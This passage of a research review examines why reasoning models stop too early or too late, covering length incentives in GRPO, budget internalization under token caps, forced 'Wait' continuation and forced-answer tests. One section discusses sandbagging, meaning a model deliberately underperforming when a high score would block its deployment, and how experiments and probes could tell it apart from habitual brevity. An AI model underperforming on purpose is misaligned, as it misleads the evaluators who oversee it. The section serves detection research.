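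The gain is eight problems out of 100, and it may not come entirely from better stopping. Ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1 sometimes draws improbable tokens that lead to mistakes. A search that favours probable tokens would avoid some of these mistakes wherever it stopped.

### Unfinished solutions

Both studies are about models that reason for too long. Huang and colleagues found that in over half of the MATH-500 responses they examined, three models kept reasoning after the correct answer first appeared. A signal that could prevent this might not help a model that is about to stop too soon.

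Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained their probes only to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. They merged each segment without an answer into the nearest segment that had one, and left out traces longer than 30,000 tokens. A low score suggests that an intermediate answer needs more work. But a trace that ends in "I give up" may contain no answer, and the training data includes no examples of that.

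They did train another probe to predict, from earlier paragraphs, whether the next answer would be correct. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, its accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a segment and 79% at its best. This is less impressive than it sounds because about 77% of the answers were correct, so always predicting "correct" would have done nearly as well. (The training gave extra weight to the rarer wrong answers, which can lower this kind of accuracy even if the probe is informative.)

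Even a perfect forecast of whether a model will succeed would be a poor signal for when to stop. In the counting problem, a model that has reached 999 − 499 − 199 is on course for the correct answer, 400, so a good probe should give it a high score. If the model stopped because of that score, it would answer 301.

The search results also show that the end-of-thinking token can rank among the most likely next tokens before the solution is finished. When the search stopped as soon as this token was among the top eight, accuracy was 79%. Requiring it to be among the top four raised accuracy to 89% and lengthened the traces by 464 tokens. The token's rank is therefore an imperfect sign of whether the reasoning is complete. A more direct test would compare the hidden states of traces that ended with and without a solution, which neither study did.

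In *ThinkEdit*, Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) found an influence on trace length in models' hidden states that may have little to do with recognising a solution. They collected models' responses to 1,000 grade-school problems and averaged the hidden states separately for traces longer than 1,000 tokens and traces shorter than 100. Adding a multiple of the difference between these averages to the hidden states of three distilled R1 models made their traces longer, and subtracting it made them shorter.

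Shorter traces were less accurate in all three models. Longer traces helped the 8B and 14B models on grade-school problems, but hurt the 1.5B model and brought no clear benefit on harder mathematics. Sun and colleagues then edited the roughly 2% of attention heads that contributed most to short reasoning, which raised accuracy by 2.4% overall and by 5.4% on short responses. Some failures in these models therefore seem to come from a general tendency towards brevity. However, short and long traces also differ in how abstractly they are written, so the edit may have improved the reasoning as well as delaying its end.

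### What the reward teaches

Such a tendency could come from reinforcement learning. In a common form of it for reasoning models, the model writes several responses to a problem, software checks the final answers, and training makes the tokens in successful responses more probable. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each response's reward $r_i$ with those of the other responses to the same problem:

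$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A positive $A_i$ makes the tokens in response $i$ more probable, including its end-of-thinking token, and a negative $A_i$ makes them less probable.

If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model that stops halfway and guesses correctly gets as much credit as one that reasons its way to the answer. But the reward doesn't penalize continuing either, so it doesn't by itself favor short traces.

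A length penalty in training creates an incentive to stop early. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and every 1,000 tokens subtracts 0.05. A model has a 20% chance of solving a hard problem after 2,000 tokens and a 45% chance after 10,000. The expected reward is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 for the short attempt and 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05 for the long one. Training would therefore favour the short attempt, even though the long one is more than twice as likely to succeed. The incentive is strongest where extra reasoning raises the chance of success slowly, which is often the case on hard problems.

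Methods for shortening traces can also lower accuracy. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, LC-R1 cut R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's responses on MATH-500 from 3,871 tokens to 2,076, but accuracy fell from 91.6% to 87.3%, which increased errors by about half. On the harder 2024 AIME, it used about 40% fewer tokens and accuracy hardly changed. Huang and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of ordinary responses and ones found by a version of their search. This shortened traces without a general loss of accuracy, so shorter reasoning need not be less accurate if the training examples are good.

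### Training under a fixed token limit

Developers usually cap response length during reinforcement learning to save computing time. The cap can act as a severe length penalty even if the reward has no length term. Suppose two of eight responses finish correctly and the other six reach the cap, four of them while on course for the right answer. The two finished responses have an advantage $A_i$ of about 1.73, and the six truncated ones have about −0.58. Training then discourages all six equally, including the four that were on course.

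In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) studied how training with such caps affects a model afterward. They trained three small models with GRPO on competition mathematics and gave no reward to truncated responses. The caps were 4k or 8k tokens for Qwen3.5-4B, and 1k or 2k for Gemma4-E2B and Nemotron-3-Nano-4B. These were tight enough that, before training, Qwen3.5-4B failed to finish within 8k tokens on 79% of its attempts at the training problems.

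The researchers then tested the models on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, with limits both below and far above the training caps. The table shows Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy in percent. "Base" is the model before this training, which could already reason at length, and the other columns show averages over three training runs.

| Token limit in the test | Base | Trained with a 4k cap | Trained with an 8k cap |
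|---|---|---|---|
| 2k | 0.0 | 17.2 | 1.3 |
| 4k | 1.1 | 35.9 | 24.3 |
| 8k | 7.8 | 44.3 | 50.2 |
| 16k | 38.9 | 47.6 | 53.7 |
| 32k | 65.6 | 48.1 | 53.7 |
| 64k | 78.3 | 48.1 | 53.7 |

Near its training cap, each trained model was far more accurate than the base model. But the base model kept improving as the token limit rose, while the trained models levelled off. With a 64k limit, the model trained with a 4k cap was 30 points less accurate than the base model and used an average of only 5,000 tokens per response, compared with 27,300. The other two model families showed the same reversal, as did all 18 training runs. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this budget internalization, because a limit meant to save computing time has become part of how the model behaves.

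Some of the gain at low limits came from answering in time. The base model often reached the limit before answering, which scored zero. When it was forced to answer after 4k tokens of reasoning, its accuracy on GPQA rose from 4.0% to 60.3%, close to the 67.2% of the model trained with a 4k cap. On the AIME, a forced answer brought the base model to only 9.4%, far below the trained model's 35.9%, because training had also taught the model to solve more problems within the same limit.

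Traces were also shorter on subjects not covered in training. On GPQA, the model trained with an 8k cap used an average of 4,560 tokens, compared with 11,150 for the base model, and scored 2.2 points lower at the highest limit. On the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, it used 8,310 tokens instead of 38,320 and scored 1.0 point lower. Many of the base model's tokens on these tasks evidently did little to improve its accuracy.

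### Removing the stop

If the trained model had only learned to produce the end-of-thinking token too soon, removing that token should restore much of the lost accuracy. Zavidnyi and colleagues tested this by using forced continuation on the model trained under the 4k cap. They deleted the end of its trace and its final answer, appended "Wait", and let it continue, up to four times per response.

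With a 64k limit, accuracy rose by 2.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 points on LiveCodeBench but did not change on the AIME. The interventions added between 2,580 and 2,740 tokens per response on average. With a 4k limit, forced continuation lowered AIME accuracy by 36.1 points, presumably because the extra reasoning pushed the answers past the limit.

Zavidnyi and colleagues conclude that the training compressed the model's reasoning rather than only teaching it to stop early. The AIME result supports this, but the test was fairly weak. Adding "Wait" brought the average AIME response to roughly 7,600 tokens, still far short of the base model's 27,300. In one of the paper's examples, the model had already found the correct answer, 25, and responded to each "Wait" by confirming it again. A model that responds the same way to a wrong answer will use more tokens without trying a new approach.

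The result also makes it harder to distinguish inability from early stopping. The model failed even when it had to continue, which suggests inability. But it could solve most of these problems before the additional training, and those 300 steps had not removed the relevant mathematics from its data or given it any reason to fail. It may have lost the tendency to explore at length, in which case a different prompt or a little more training could restore the ability.

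### Which part of the training matters

Zavidnyi and colleagues varied the training of Qwen3.5-4B to find the cause. The table shows AIME accuracy in percent at token limits of 8k and 64k. All reinforcement learning runs had an 8k cap.

| Training | Tested at 8k | Tested at 64k |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 9.2 | 78.8 |
| Standard GRPO | 50.4 | 56.5 |
| Easier problems | 20.7 | 72.0 |
| Truncated responses ignored | 38.3 | 59.7 |
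| Extra penalty for approaching the cap | 44.2 | 50.0 |
| Forced answer after truncation | 7.0 | 77.2 |
| Strong pull towards the base model | 32.4 | 70.1 |
| Imitating traces that ended naturally within 4k | 7.8 | 83.0 |
| Imitating traces cut off at 4k | 18.5 | 40.4 |

Each variant had only one training run, and most of the figures have a margin of error of 8 to 11 points, so small differences mean little. The large differences follow a pattern. Variants lost little accuracy at 64k when few responses reached the cap or when the model could still earn a reward after reaching it, but those variants gained little or nothing at 8k. No variant kept both the full gain at 8k and the base model's accuracy at 64k.

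Ignoring truncated responses removed the direct penalty for exceeding the length cap but did not solve the problem. The model still learned only from responses short enough to finish within the cap. GRPO's weighting of responses of different lengths was a suspected source of bias towards short correct answers, but changing it made almost no difference.

The last two rows involve no reinforcement learning. In both, the model imitated its own correct responses, with at most 4k tokens of reasoning. In one set, the reasoning had ended naturally. In the other, the researchers had cut longer traces off at 4k tokens, forced an answer, and kept only the traces that gave a correct one. Imitating the natural traces did no harm, while imitating the truncated ones halved the model's accuracy at 64k, so short examples alone are not enough to produce the effect.

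### Why early stopping needs no aim

The imitation experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to underperform without intending to fail. Every example ended in a correct answer, and nothing in the training rewarded a wrong one. The model became more likely to stop reasoning early and answer, as in the examples. On harder problems, this produces errors.

The model may not represent the cap. The short successes may have just shifted the lengths it tends to produce, and Zavidnyi and colleagues note that their tests can't distinguish these explanations. Average lengths did follow the caps. When tested with a high limit, Gemma4-E2B averaged 1,050 tokens after training with a 1k cap and 1,900 after training with a 2k cap, and Nemotron's averages were almost the same. But even if a model did represent the cap, that would not give it a reason to score low.

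Evidence against this explanation would have to show that stopping depends on what failure would achieve. If a model stopped early on arithmetic only when a notice said that a high score would prevent its deployment, a general habit of brevity could not explain the difference. Showing that a change in the prompt shortens reasoning is not enough. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained another version of Qwen3.5-4B with a sentence in its trace stating a 4k budget. When they later included that sentence but allowed 64k tokens, responses averaged 2,500 tokens, compared with 5,600 without it, and AIME accuracy was 38.3% instead of 52.2%. The sentence offered no advantage for failing, but the model had learned to associate it with short traces. A fair test would therefore compare notices that imply the same amount of work and differ only in the consequences of a low score.

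Early stopping would also be suspicious if it appeared only in sensitive subjects while the model reasoned at length on equally hard problems in other subjects. But it could still be a habit if the training examples in the sensitive subjects had been unusually short. Comparing the model with a version saved before the relevant training would help settle this.

Probing a model's hidden states could provide further evidence. If a reliable probe indicates that the model has found the right answer but it gives a wrong one, stopping too soon is a poor explanation for the error. Models also replace correct answers with wrong ones when they reason for too long, so this mismatch would suggest sandbagging only if it became more common when the model had something to gain from failing.

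An innocent explanation for early stopping may not be right for every model. The models in the budget study were small, most of the tests were in mathematics, and all the reinforcement learning used GRPO or close variants. To apply the study's findings to a particular model, a researcher would want to know the token limits used in its training and how the developer scored truncated responses. Outsiders often have neither piece of information about closed models.

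## Forced continuation after the model has stopped

Zavidnyi and colleagues used forced continuation to test whether a model was stopping too soon. Most other published results come from researchers trying to raise benchmark scores rather than explain errors, so it is often unclear whether stopping too soon caused the failures that more reasoning fixed.

### The "Wait" procedure

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *s1* and called it budget forcing. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a conventional model, on 1,000 questions paired with long reasoning traces. The resulting model, s1-32B, reasons at length and ends its traces on its own.

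When s1-32B is about to end its reasoning trace, the software suppresses the end-of-thinking token and appends the word "Wait". The model then continues from the whole text, as if it had written "Wait" itself. The software can repeat this a chosen number of times before it lets the trace end and the model writes its answer.

In the counting problem, a model that stopped at 301 might take the missing step after "Wait" and reach 400. In the paper's example, s1-32B is asked how many times the letter "r" occurs in "raspberry". It concludes that the answer is 2, then corrects this to 3 after "Wait". Unlike the model in the counting problem, s1-32B had finished its count and got it wrong. Forced continuation can repair both kinds of error, but only the omitted step is a case of premature termination. Distinguishing the two requires checking whether the original trace contained a complete solution.

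With two or more interventions per problem, s1-32B's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 56.7% on AIME 2024, from 56.6% to 59.6% on GPQA Diamond, and from 92.6% to 93.0% on MATH500. Since the model gave one answer per problem, it gained two correct answers out of 30 on AIME, six out of 198 on GPQA, and two out of 500 on MATH500. Gains this small could easily be due to chance.

Muennighoff and colleagues also varied how many times they suppressed the stop on AIME 2024. Accuracy rose with two and then four suppressions, and levelled off at six. Suppressing the stop too often could send the model into a loop in which it repeated itself instead of reasoning further. The model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, also limits how long it can continue.

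*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that repeated interventions had erratic effects. s1's accuracy rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth. The paper also questions the curve that made the method well known, in which accuracy climbs steadily with the number of thinking tokens. Most and perhaps all of that climb comes from the other half of budget forcing, which cuts traces short. A model that has to answer after a few hundred tokens does badly, so the curve starts low and rises as the limit loosens. The curve therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a model reasons past the point where it would have stopped.

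### What the appended word does

Suppressing the end-of-thinking token changes the probabilities of all the others. If $P(e)$ is the probability of that token, every other token $v$ now has the probability

$$P'(v) = \frac{P(v)}{1 - P(e)}$$

At the end of a finished solution, $P(e)$ may be 0.98. Suppressing $e$ then raises the probability of a token from 0.002 to 0.10, so the model is likely to continue with a word it would otherwise almost never have generated. Appending a cue such as "Wait" avoids this by supplying the next word, which often precedes a correction in training data.

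Muennighoff and colleagues compared several cues, suppressing the stop twice in each case. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Intervention | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Stop suppressed, nothing appended | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
| "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

Suppressing the stop without adding a cue such as "Wait" lowered accuracy on two of the three test sets, so more reasoning does not help by itself. "Wait" was the best cue, but it beat "Hmm" by only one AIME problem.

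### Mixed results in later studies

The largest improvements came from a model whose reasoning researchers had been cutting short. Tarunokusumo and Cunha (2025), in *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on 525 long traces. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and divided its reasoning into steps of at most 256 tokens, with "Wait" between them. Accuracy rose steadily as the number of steps increased from one to 16, but stayed below 70%.

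However, 256 tokens were far too few for a model that had learned from traces thousands of tokens long. With a single step, 75% of its responses hit the limit. In these cases, "Wait" extended a trace that the software had cut off before the model chose to stop. When Tarunokusumo and Cunha gave the same model up to 32,000 tokens and no "Wait", it reached its highest accuracy. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from no longer cutting the traces short.

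Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SkillFactory*, tested forced continuation on six tasks that differed from the training problems. They compared three small models: one trained with reinforcement learning only; one trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces; and the SkillFactory model, which was trained on its own attempts, rearranged into a sequence of trying, checking and trying again, before reinforcement learning. Each model could first generate up to 4,096 tokens. The software then appended a cue asking for another attempt and raised the limit to 8,192 tokens in total. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after this continuation.

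| Task | Reinforcement learning only | R1 traces | SkillFactory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (reach a target number by arithmetic) | 13.8 → 15.0 | 7.1 → 11.8 | 17.5 → 22.8 |
| Acronym (form a word from initial letters) | 10.2 → 8.0 | 9.1 → 11.0 | 10.8 → 10.5 |
| Letter Countdown (unscramble a word) | 12.0 → 11.9 | 7.0 → 7.8 | 14.6 → 12.1 |
| Multiplication | 24.6 → 31.4 | 25.8 → 25.1 | 35.2 → 36.6 |
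| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 62.8 → 62.8 | 50.9 → 52.1 | 60.9 → 59.8 |
| GSM8K | 68.3 → 68.8 | 51.3 → 49.6 | 67.7 → 66.1 |

Accuracy rose in nine of the 18 cases, fell in eight and stayed the same in one. The gains were larger than the losses, so each model improved slightly on average. But some of the gains did not come from continuing a model that had stopped too early. Sprague and colleagues say that some came from models that had been repeating the same piece of reasoning until the cue interrupted them. The procedure also doubled the token limit, which would have helped any response that had reached the original limit.

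All three models improved on Countdown, perhaps because a model can easily check an answer by redoing the arithmetic. When the SkillFactory model checked its answers to Countdown puzzles with three numbers, it reliably recognised right and wrong answers, with F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.92 respectively. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model identifies most answers of a given kind and is usually right when it does.) On Letter Countdown, its F1 score for right answers was only 0.34, partly because it could not reliably tell which strings of letters were English words. A model that cannot recognise its own right answers will sometimes abandon them when forced to continue, and accuracy on this task fell by 2.5 points. This pattern does not always hold, since the model was about equally bad at recognising correct three-digit products, yet its multiplication scores rose slightly.

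Larger reasoning models gained less. Nogueira, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models*, forced continuation only when the model's certainty was low. Whenever the model tried to stop, the software had it write a final answer and used the lowest token probability in that answer as its certainty. For example, if the three digits of an answer had probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.60, the certainty would be 0.60. The model could stop if its certainty was above a threshold; otherwise, the software replaced the stop with "Wait".

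On AIME 2025, this left the accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B roughly unchanged at 48%. It sometimes lowered the accuracy of R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which was 51% without intervention. Nogueira and colleagues do not report how large the loss was. Their procedure also stopped traces early when certainty was high, but stopping early alone had hardly changed the larger model's accuracy, so the forced continuation is the more likely cause of the loss.

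The same experiments suggest why more reasoning may not help. As the models reasoned for longer, their average certainty kept rising towards 1, even after the number of correct answers had levelled off. Every model still got at least a quarter of the problems wrong, so some models had become more certain of wrong answers. A model that is already certain of a wrong answer will probably respond to "Wait" by confirming it.

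In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) left s1-style forcing out of their main comparisons because it lowered the accuracy of reasoning models. The "Wait" test by Zavidnyi and colleagues produced small gains at best. Forced continuation therefore hasn't produced the large, consistent gains we would expect if these models failed mainly because they stopped too soon. All of these tests used open-weight models.

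### Counting repairs and losses separately

A change in overall accuracy reflects both the wrong answers corrected and the right answers spoiled. The SkillFactory model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 67.7% to 66.1%, a net loss of about 21 of the 1,319 test questions. Forced continuation might have spoiled 21 right answers and corrected none, or spoiled 121 and corrected 100. In the second case, continuing would often have let the model solve problems it had first failed, so inability would be a poor explanation for those failures.

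In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 problems and gets 60 right. Forcing it to continue on all 100 has two effects that can be counted separately: it corrects 8 wrong answers and spoils 5 right ones.

| First answer | Right after continuing | Wrong after continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Right (60) | 55 | 5 |
| Wrong (40) | 8 | 32 |

Accuracy rises from 60% to 63%, which is weak evidence that continuing helps. If repairs and losses were equally likely, at least 8 of the 13 changes would be repairs 29% of the time.

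The net effect also depends on how many answers were right at first. In the example, continuation repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils about 8% of right ones. If $a$ is the original accuracy, $r$ the share of wrong answers repaired and $s$ the share of right answers spoiled, the new accuracy is

$$a' = a(1-s) + (1-a)\,r$$

This is higher than $a$ only if $a$ is below $r/(r+s)$, which here is about 71%. A model that started at 90% and had the same rates would drop to 84.5%. The same rates can therefore raise scores on a hard test and lower them on an easy one. This may partly explain why the SkillFactory model gained on Countdown, where it was wrong more than 80% of the time, and lost on GSM8K, where it was wrong about a third of the time. It doesn't explain the loss on Letter Countdown, where most answers were also wrong.

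Continuing only the wrong answers, to test whether they are recoverable, would overstate the benefit of forced continuation. In the example, it would give 68% instead of 63%, because the 5 losses could not occur. The answer key would be used to choose which answers the model reconsiders, and nobody has the key in ordinary use. The cue would also amount to telling the model that it was wrong, because it would never follow a right answer.

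On multiple-choice tests, this mistake can make random guessing look like recovery. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly, and "Wait" always makes it drop its answer and pick one of the other three at random. If the experimenter continues only the 40 wrong answers, about 13 become right, and the model seems to have recovered a third of its failures. If the experimenter continues all 100, the model also loses its 60 right answers, and accuracy falls from 60% to about 13%.

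Nogueira and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing traces based on the model's own uncertainty, which doesn't require the answer key. Researchers using this method should still report how many correct answers the model abandoned when it was forced to continue.

### Comparing continuation with a fresh attempt

Some of the 8 repairs might have come just from having a second try, so the experimenter also needs to have the model answer the original question again from scratch. Suppose these fresh attempts solve 7 of the 40 problems the model first got wrong. Continuation repaired only one more, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

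The fresh attempts show that the model can solve those 7 problems, but they also weaken the case that early stopping caused the first attempts to fail. The model was free to stop at any point in the fresh attempts, and it recovered nearly as many answers as it did under forced continuation. The first attempts may have failed because of an unlucky choice of approach or an arithmetic error.

Fresh attempts would also replace some right answers with wrong ones. Both rounds come from the same model under the same conditions, so they have the same expected accuracy, and on average a second round loses as many right answers as it gains. If it corrects 7 answers, we would expect it to lose about 7, whereas continuation lost 5. Any advantage continuation has in this example comes as much from keeping right answers as from finding new ones, which makes sense because the model can still see its earlier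 work.

Comparing continuation with fresh attempts is fair only if both use about the same number of tokens. If a continuation adds 4,000 tokens and a fresh attempt takes 8,000, one fresh attempt should be compared with two rounds of continuation. The practical alternative for raising accuracy is majority voting, in which the model makes several fresh attempts and the most common answer is chosen. Muennighoff and colleagues compared budget forcing with voting, but they took the votes from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model they had trained to make s1-32B, so the comparison doesn't show whether s1-32B would have done as well by starting again.

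To test whether early stopping caused the errors, an experimenter can divide the 40 wrong traces into those that ended with a complete but mistaken solution and those that ended without a complete solution. Suppose 10 ended without one, continuation repaired 6 of them, and fresh attempts at the same 10 problems solved only 2. This would be better evidence of premature termination than the total of 8, because the repairs would be concentrated in the traces that had stopped too soon. With only 10 traces, the experiment would still need repeating on a larger set.

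### Separating the extra reasoning from the hint

Adding "Wait" gives a model more room to reason but also suggests that something is wrong, and either effect could lead to a corrected answer. A neutral cue such as "Continuing from here" can help separate the two because it extends the trace without casting doubt on the answer. If the neutral cue corrects as many answers as "Wait", the extra reasoning was probably enough. If only "Wait" works, the model needed a prompt to look for an error, and its failure had less to do with the length of its reasoning.

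Testing the cues on answers that were already right is also useful, because a cue that expresses doubt may make a model more likely to change any answer, right or wrong. If "Wait" corrects 8 wrong answers and spoils 5 right ones, while the neutral cue corrects 5 and spoils 2, both cues produce a net gain of 3, and "Wait" has only made the model change its answers more often.

None of the cues that Muennighoff and colleagues compared is quite neutral. "Hmm" expresses doubt, and "Alternatively" suggests a new approach. Appending nothing gives no hint, but it forces the model to continue with improbable tokens, so a poor result could be due to the awkward restart.

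### Why a failed continuation doesn't prove inability

A model that still fails after "Wait" may lack the skill to solve the problem, or it may be unable to use this particular intervention. s1-32B was trained on the kind of traces that models write when they backtrack and correct themselves. Another model's training data may rarely or never have included "Wait" after a finished solution, so the model could treat it as a cue to restate the answer.

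Reinforcement learning with a token limit can make this worse. *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model made to continue past the limit has to reason from a longer text than any it encountered in training, and that its reasoning often becomes repetitive and wordy. Forcing a model to continue can therefore fail even when it stopped too early out of habit.

The old trace is another obstacle, because after "Wait" the model still has its mistaken solution in its context. Feng and colleagues found that deleting a failed branch made later success more likely. Wu, Qu and colleagues tested a method that discards the old trace. The model reasons for up to 16,000 tokens, writes a summary of one or two paragraphs, and starts again with only the question and the summary. They compared this with two methods that keep the previous reasoning in full. In one, the model checks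 its last attempt and corrects it if necessary, and in the other it tries to improve on that attempt.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 without training in these methods. HMMT is a mathematics competition for high-school students, and FrontierScience consists of expert-written problems in physics, chemistry and biology. The model had 12 rounds per problem on the first two test sets and 16 on FrontierScience.

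| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT, November 2025 | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 46.0 | 39.8 | 23.3 |
| Check the previous attempt | 48.9 | 46.7 | 29.7 |
| Improve the previous attempt | 53.8 | 50.0 | 27.8 |
| Continue from a summary | 59.4 | 56.7 | 29.5 |

On HMMT, continuing from a summary raised accuracy by 17 points, while checking the previous attempt raised it by 7, so the form of the continuation affects how much ability a test reveals. A researcher who tried only checking would have concluded that many more of the failures were beyond the model. Both gains compare 12 or 16 rounds with a single attempt, so they don't show that continuing is better than voting among the same number of fresh attempts.

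Aghajohari and colleagues found something similar with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, whose accuracy in ordinary use levelled off at about 32,000 tokens. They then had the model reason in chunks, deleting most of the earlier text after each chunk and keeping only the question and the most recent part of the trace. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the model kept improving at greater lengths and did considerably better than it had with the full trace, without any new training or an appended cue to continue. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that, with less text in view, the model behaves as if it had more room left and so ends its trace less often.

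Wu, Qu and colleagues also tested their method on competition problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had failed in all of 256 separate attempts. By the usual standard of repeated sampling, the model seemed unable to solve them. With summaries and 256,000 tokens per run, it solved 20% of them at least once in 16 runs.

The result doesn't show that summaries are more efficient than fresh attempts. Sixteen runs of 256,000 tokens use about as many tokens as 256 attempts of 16,000, roughly the most this model writes in one attempt. The model might solve some of the problems in, say, one attempt out of 500. It would fail such a problem 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, and a second set of 256 attempts would have about a 40% chance of solving it. Either way, the model solved problems that it had failed hundreds of times, so a few failures after "Wait" are weak evidence that a model can't solve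 a problem.

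## Changing the thinking budget

Forced continuation makes a model keep reasoning after it has tried to stop. An experimenter can also stop the reasoning early, change the limit on its length, or mislead the model about how much budget it has. These interventions help show whether a wrong answer came from too little reasoning, too much reasoning, or a problem that a different budget would not fix.

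### Forced answers

When a token limit cuts off a trace, forcing an answer can show whether the reasoning so far was enough to solve the problem. If the answer is right, the model had only failed to finish. If it is wrong, the model may have needed more tokens or been unable to solve the problem. Forcing answers at later points helps distinguish these two explanations, since accuracy should rise with the budget if the model only needed more tokens.

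*ThinkBit* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) used forced answers to test compressed versions of Qwen3-1.7B. Compression stores a model's weights in fewer bits, which saves memory but introduces rounding errors that can damage reasoning. Two of the versions below come from Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, and one is Sukthanker and Cameron's own. The table shows percent accuracy on MATH-500 when the model had to answer after the given number of thinking tokens. In the last column, it instead had up to 32k tokens to finish on its own.

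| Version | Size (GB) | 1k | 2k | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k, not forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.44 | 74.2 | 77.0 | 82.4 | 86.0 | 90.0 | 90.2 |
| Unsloth Q2_K | 0.78 | 41.4 | 41.8 | 43.2 | 40.4 | 41.4 | 27.8 |
| Unsloth UD-IQ2_M | 0.71 | 28.2 | 26.8 | 27.8 | 25.6 | 24.8 | 14.2 |
| ThinkBit | 0.52 | 40.6 | 42.0 | 43.4 | 42.6 | 41.0 | 39.0 |

UD-IQ2_M scored 14.2% when left to finish and 24.8% when forced to answer at 16k tokens, half the original limit. Q2_K scored 27.8% and 41.4%. Forcing an answer therefore gained UD-IQ2_M 53 of the 500 problems and Q2_K 68. The software always chose the most probable token, so both runs of a model should have produced the same first 16k tokens, and the gains should have come from traces that were still unfinished then. These models often fail to finish at all, for example by repeating themselves until they reach the limit, which is the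 reverse of premature termination.

Failure to finish can also distort comparisons between models. The ThinkBit version beat Q2_K by 11 points when both were left to finish on their own, but they were within half a point of each other when both had to answer at 16k tokens. A reader who saw only the first result could easily mistake a difference in finishing for a difference in mathematical ability.

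However, failing to finish explains only part of the accuracy lost to compression. Q2_K scored 62 points lower than the original model, and forcing an answer at 16k tokens recovered 14 of those points. The original's accuracy rose from 74.2% to 90.0% as the budget grew from 1k to 16k tokens, while Q2_K scored 41.4% at both budgets. The compressed models had largely lost the ability to benefit from longer reasoning, so a larger budget would not have fixed most of their failures.

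Always choosing the most probable token may have caused much of the looping. With ordinary sampling and no forced answers, UD-IQ2_M scored 24.6% and Q2_K 41.9%, almost the same as their scores without sampling but with forced answers at 16k. They still closed only 47% and 56% of their traces, compared with 99% for the original. Sukthanker and Cameron report forced answers only for the runs without sampling, so it is unclear how much forcing would have raised the sampled scores.

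The larger models finished most of their reasoning traces in their Q2_K versions, with Qwen3-8B finishing 95% and Qwen3-14B 99%. But a more heavily compressed version of Qwen3-8B finished only 40% and scored 35%, even though 89% of its finished traces gave the right answer. Its ability may well be higher than 35%, but it is probably lower than 89% because the problems it finished were likely easier than the rest.

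### Accuracy along a trace

Forcing an answer at many points in the same trace shows how accuracy changes as reasoning continues. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, did this with six open-weight models and 963 questions, drawing 16 traces per question from each model. They divided every trace into steps of about 256 tokens. At the end of each step, they closed the trace, sampled 16 answers, and recorded the share that were correct.

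If the resulting curve shows that accuracy was still rising when the model stopped, the model probably stopped too soon. More reasoning of the same kind would probably not have helped if accuracy had been flat for thousands of tokens. Guan and colleagues found that most steps late in the traces left accuracy unchanged, and that in some late stretches more steps lowered it than raised it. These models therefore did not generally stop while accuracy was rising, though a minority of traces could have ended that way without changing the overall pattern.

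For each trace, Guan and colleagues also found the earliest point where measured accuracy was highest. They then calculated how far accuracy had fallen by the end and what share of the thinking tokens came after the peak. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Test set | Accuracy without thinking (%) | Accuracy with full thinking (%) | Fall from peak to end (points) | Thinking tokens after peak (%) |
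|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024–2026 | 13.1 | 67.2 | 4.9 | 57.2 |
| MATH500 | 69.1 | 94.6 | 1.8 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 37.0 | 63.2 | 17.0 | 61.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.8 | 62.1 | 12.4 | 59.9 |

Across all four test sets, 64.3% of thinking tokens came after the peak, and accuracy fell by 9.0 points. The share of tokens after the peak was 41% for gpt-oss-20b and between 65% and 74% for the other five models.

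Chance makes both figures too high, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be a lucky one. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly at each of 30 points, roughly as many as an average trace in this study has. With 16 answers per point, the highest measured accuracy would average about 75%, so the trace would seem to lose 25 points even though nothing had changed. This example is extreme, since there is no noise where the model is always right or always wrong. But in Guan and colleagues' own checks, both figures were higher with only 4 answers per point: the average fall was 11.1 points, and 74.7% of tokens came after the peak. Using more than 16 answers would therefore probably lower both figures.

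The share of tokens after the peak has another flaw as a measure of overthinking. If a trace never leads to a right answer, its accuracy is zero throughout, so its earliest "peak" is at the beginning and all of its tokens count as coming after it. A trace in which a model gave up without making progress would therefore get the highest possible overthinking score.

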